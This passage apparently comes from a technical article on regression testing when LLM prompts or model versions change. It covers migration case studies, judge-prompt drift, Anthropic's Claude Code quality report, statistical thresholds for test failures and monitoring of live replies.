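| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
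| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The researchers chose tests that these models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so a prompt for an easy task would probably see fewer changes.

The 3.9-point loss on IFBench shrank to 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in format. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions about as well as before but matched the required format less exactly. Such format errors could stop a payment program, though they might not matter in a chat.

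The shift can be much larger when the task is a judgement with no fixed answer. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers awaiting a decision at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Given the same prompt and the same two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 put 82% on the accept side and Claude Opus 5.5 put 12%. Of the human reviews, 31% were on the accept side. In a larger comparison of 183 randomly chosen papers, the accept share fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5.

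The two versions still differed by 79 points after Guo reworded the prompt to include that about 30% of papers are accepted. But they ranked papers in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 papers. A team that uses a fixed cutoff, such as a score of 3 or more, therefore has to recheck it for each version.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

Two companies have published numbers on moving their prompts to new models, with different results. Tursio's prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Some of the failures occurred because the prompts left out a rule. For example, GPT-4.1 often didn't sort the results for questions about a trend "over time". This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that unstated requirements are more likely to break on a new version.

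Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules, and every test then passed on GPT-4.1. But Tripathi and colleagues describe a procedure of editing the prompts until all the tests pass, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the prompts will work on new questions.

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had less trouble replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried the old prompt on 11 models, starting with a quick check of whether each could keep to the required XML format. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models failed, and Qwen3-32B had trouble until the team added examples of correct output. Of the nine remaining models, six gave clearly more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets.

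The team then tried five adapted prompts on one of the six, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. None was clearly better than the old prompt on both test sets, and the one from Amazon's own rewriting tool scored about 3 points lower than the old prompt on one set.

The two companies also applied different standards. Tursio wanted every test to pass, while Verint compared average accuracy with an old, weak model's. At Verint, some answers that used to be right may well have become wrong without affecting its decision.

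Advice from providers has varied too. tianpan.co's *Few-Shot Rot* (2026) quotes a summary of OpenAI's earlier advice, which was to start from a fresh baseline instead of carrying over every old instruction. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* instead tells developers to keep the old prompt at first and edit it only to fix failures they have measured. It proposes these comparisons:

1. The old model with the old prompt and settings.
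2. The new model with the same prompt and the same reasoning effort.
3. The new model with the same prompt and effort one level lower.
4. The new model with the smallest edit that fixes a measured failure.

The later advice is the better starting point because it involves changing one thing at a time. An old prompt may still contain instructions that only made up for an older model's weaknesses, so a shorter version is worth testing as a separate step.

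Keeping the same reasoning effort after switching models may require setting it explicitly. GPT-5.6 uses medium effort if a request doesn't specify one, while requests to GPT-5.4 commonly ran with no reasoning. Moving from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 raises the default from medium to high, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

Even a minor model update can stop an instruction in a prompt from working. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that prompts written for Fable 5 should work well on 5.1 unchanged. Fable 5.1 usually obeys an instruction to answer without reasoning first, but in Anthropic's tests, such an instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Reasoning counts toward the limit on a reply's length, so on 5.2 a request with a low limit can end before the model has written any answer.

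### Small edits with large effects

Rewording a prompt can break the structure of its replies, though developers often treat it as tidying. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Zhu tested how such edits affect replies that must have three sections. LLM judges found the structure broken in 8 of 48 cases when the prompt stated this requirement, and in 34 of 48 when it only implied it. The average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

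This failure was sudden, but the rewording was hardly harmless, since it made an essential requirement less clear. The sample is also small. Each of the three judges marked replies from the other two providers' models, so the 48 verdicts probably cover only 24 replies.

Zhu then changed the judge's prompt but kept the same replies. With the first version, ChatGPT marked the structure as broken in all eight of Gemini's replies to the less explicit prompt and gave them an average score of 0. With the next two versions, it marked none as broken and gave averages of 8 and 10. These eight replies appear to be among the 34 failures, so part of the main result may come from the judge. A short program that checks for the three sections would have been a better grader. The study better supports its recommendation to keep the judge's version fixed and never combine scores from different versions.

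Providers can make the same kind of mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes. One was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer sets. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

The line passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic released it on April 16. The company later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The report doesn't give the test's run-to-run variation, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be due to chance.

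The other two changes did not affect the system prompt. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, and a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to describe a vague, general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and it credits users who sent in specific examples.

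### A routine for every change

The same routine works for an edited prompt and for a new model:

1. Save the prompt, the model version, the settings and the grader together, under one version number.
2. Use a fixed model version if the provider offers one.
3. Rerun the regression tests, the saved cases that used to work, after every change.
4. List the cases that the change fixed and the ones it broke.
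5. Release the change to a small share of users first, and keep the old version ready.
6. Add every new failure to the tests.

Many teams don't even document their prompt changes. Chen and colleagues cite a study of real projects in which developers documented only 21.9% of them.

Changes outside the prompt also call for retesting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the tests after a new model version, a new template, a change to the document search or a major update to the documents. Terragni suggests rerunning metamorphic relations after the same changes and checking whether the share of violations rises.

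A limited release can expose faults that the tests missed. If a shop receives 1,000 emails a day and sends 5% of them to a new version of its prompt, that version handles 100 emails in two days. A fault that affects one email in 50 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once among them.

### How many failures a test should allow

In ordinary software, one failed regression test usually means something has broken. But a prompt that gets each email right 99% of the time will get all 100 emails in a test set right in only 37% of runs, so if the shop demanded a perfect result, it would reject this prompt nearly two times in three. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out a similar problem with tests that expect exactly the same text as before.

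The shop could instead allow up to three failures in 100. A prompt that is still 99% accurate would fail this test about 2% of the time, but one that had dropped to 95% would pass about 26% of the time. Running each email five times and allowing up to ten failures in 500 runs makes both errors rarer. The 99% accurate prompt would fail about 1% of the time, and a prompt that had dropped to 95% on these emails would pass less than once in 1,000 tests.

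It takes many more runs to tell whether a particular email has got worse. If it passed all ten runs with the old version, it has to fail at least five out of ten with the new one before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Xu and Wu also found that when they compared a single run of each version, only 43% of the questions that had truly regressed went from right to wrong. Of all the questions that went from right to wrong, half had truly regressed, and a few had improved.

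Grouping similar cases can reveal regressions that are hard to detect in any single case. *CASPER* (2026) looks for regressions in slices, which are groups of related cases that a model should handle about equally well. Suppose the shop has ten emails, each about several orders, and runs each email ten times with the old and new versions. If the old version never fails and the new one fails once on each email, no single email gives clear evidence of a regression. But the group as a whole went from 0 failures in 100 runs to 10, a difference that would happen by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 comparisons. If the shop also tests hundreds of simpler emails, the overall failure rate might barely change.

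### Watching live replies

Regression tests cover only situations that someone has thought of or already seen. Tripathi and colleagues' existing tests protected only current uses, so they added 110 questions based on hundreds of real workloads. Such a set still can't include kinds of questions that no customer has asked yet.

Some checks can run on every live reply. The invented shop can count how often the payment program rejects a reply, how often the model returns 0 to ask for an employee's help, and how often a refund exceeds what the customer paid. A sudden change in any of these counts is worth investigating, even if nobody has complained. Zhu recommends watching the worst-performing group as well as the average.

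A well-formed but wrong amount is harder to catch, so the shop also has to check a sample of replies. tianpan.co's *The Model Upgrade Trap* (2026) recommends having an LLM judge, fixed at one version, grade 1% to 5% of live replies. At 2%, that would be 20 emails a day. If the prompt gets one email in 100 wrong, the sample will contain a mistake on only about 18% of days, and the judge could still miss it.

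When live results get worse, rerunning the regression tests helps explain why. If the saved cases now fail too, the model or its settings have probably changed. If they still pass, customers are probably sending something new, and the shop should check the latest failures for a feature missing from its test cases.

Complaints help as well. A customer who receives $40 instead of $65 will probably write back, but one who is refunded too much probably won't, so the shop should check more of its larger refunds.
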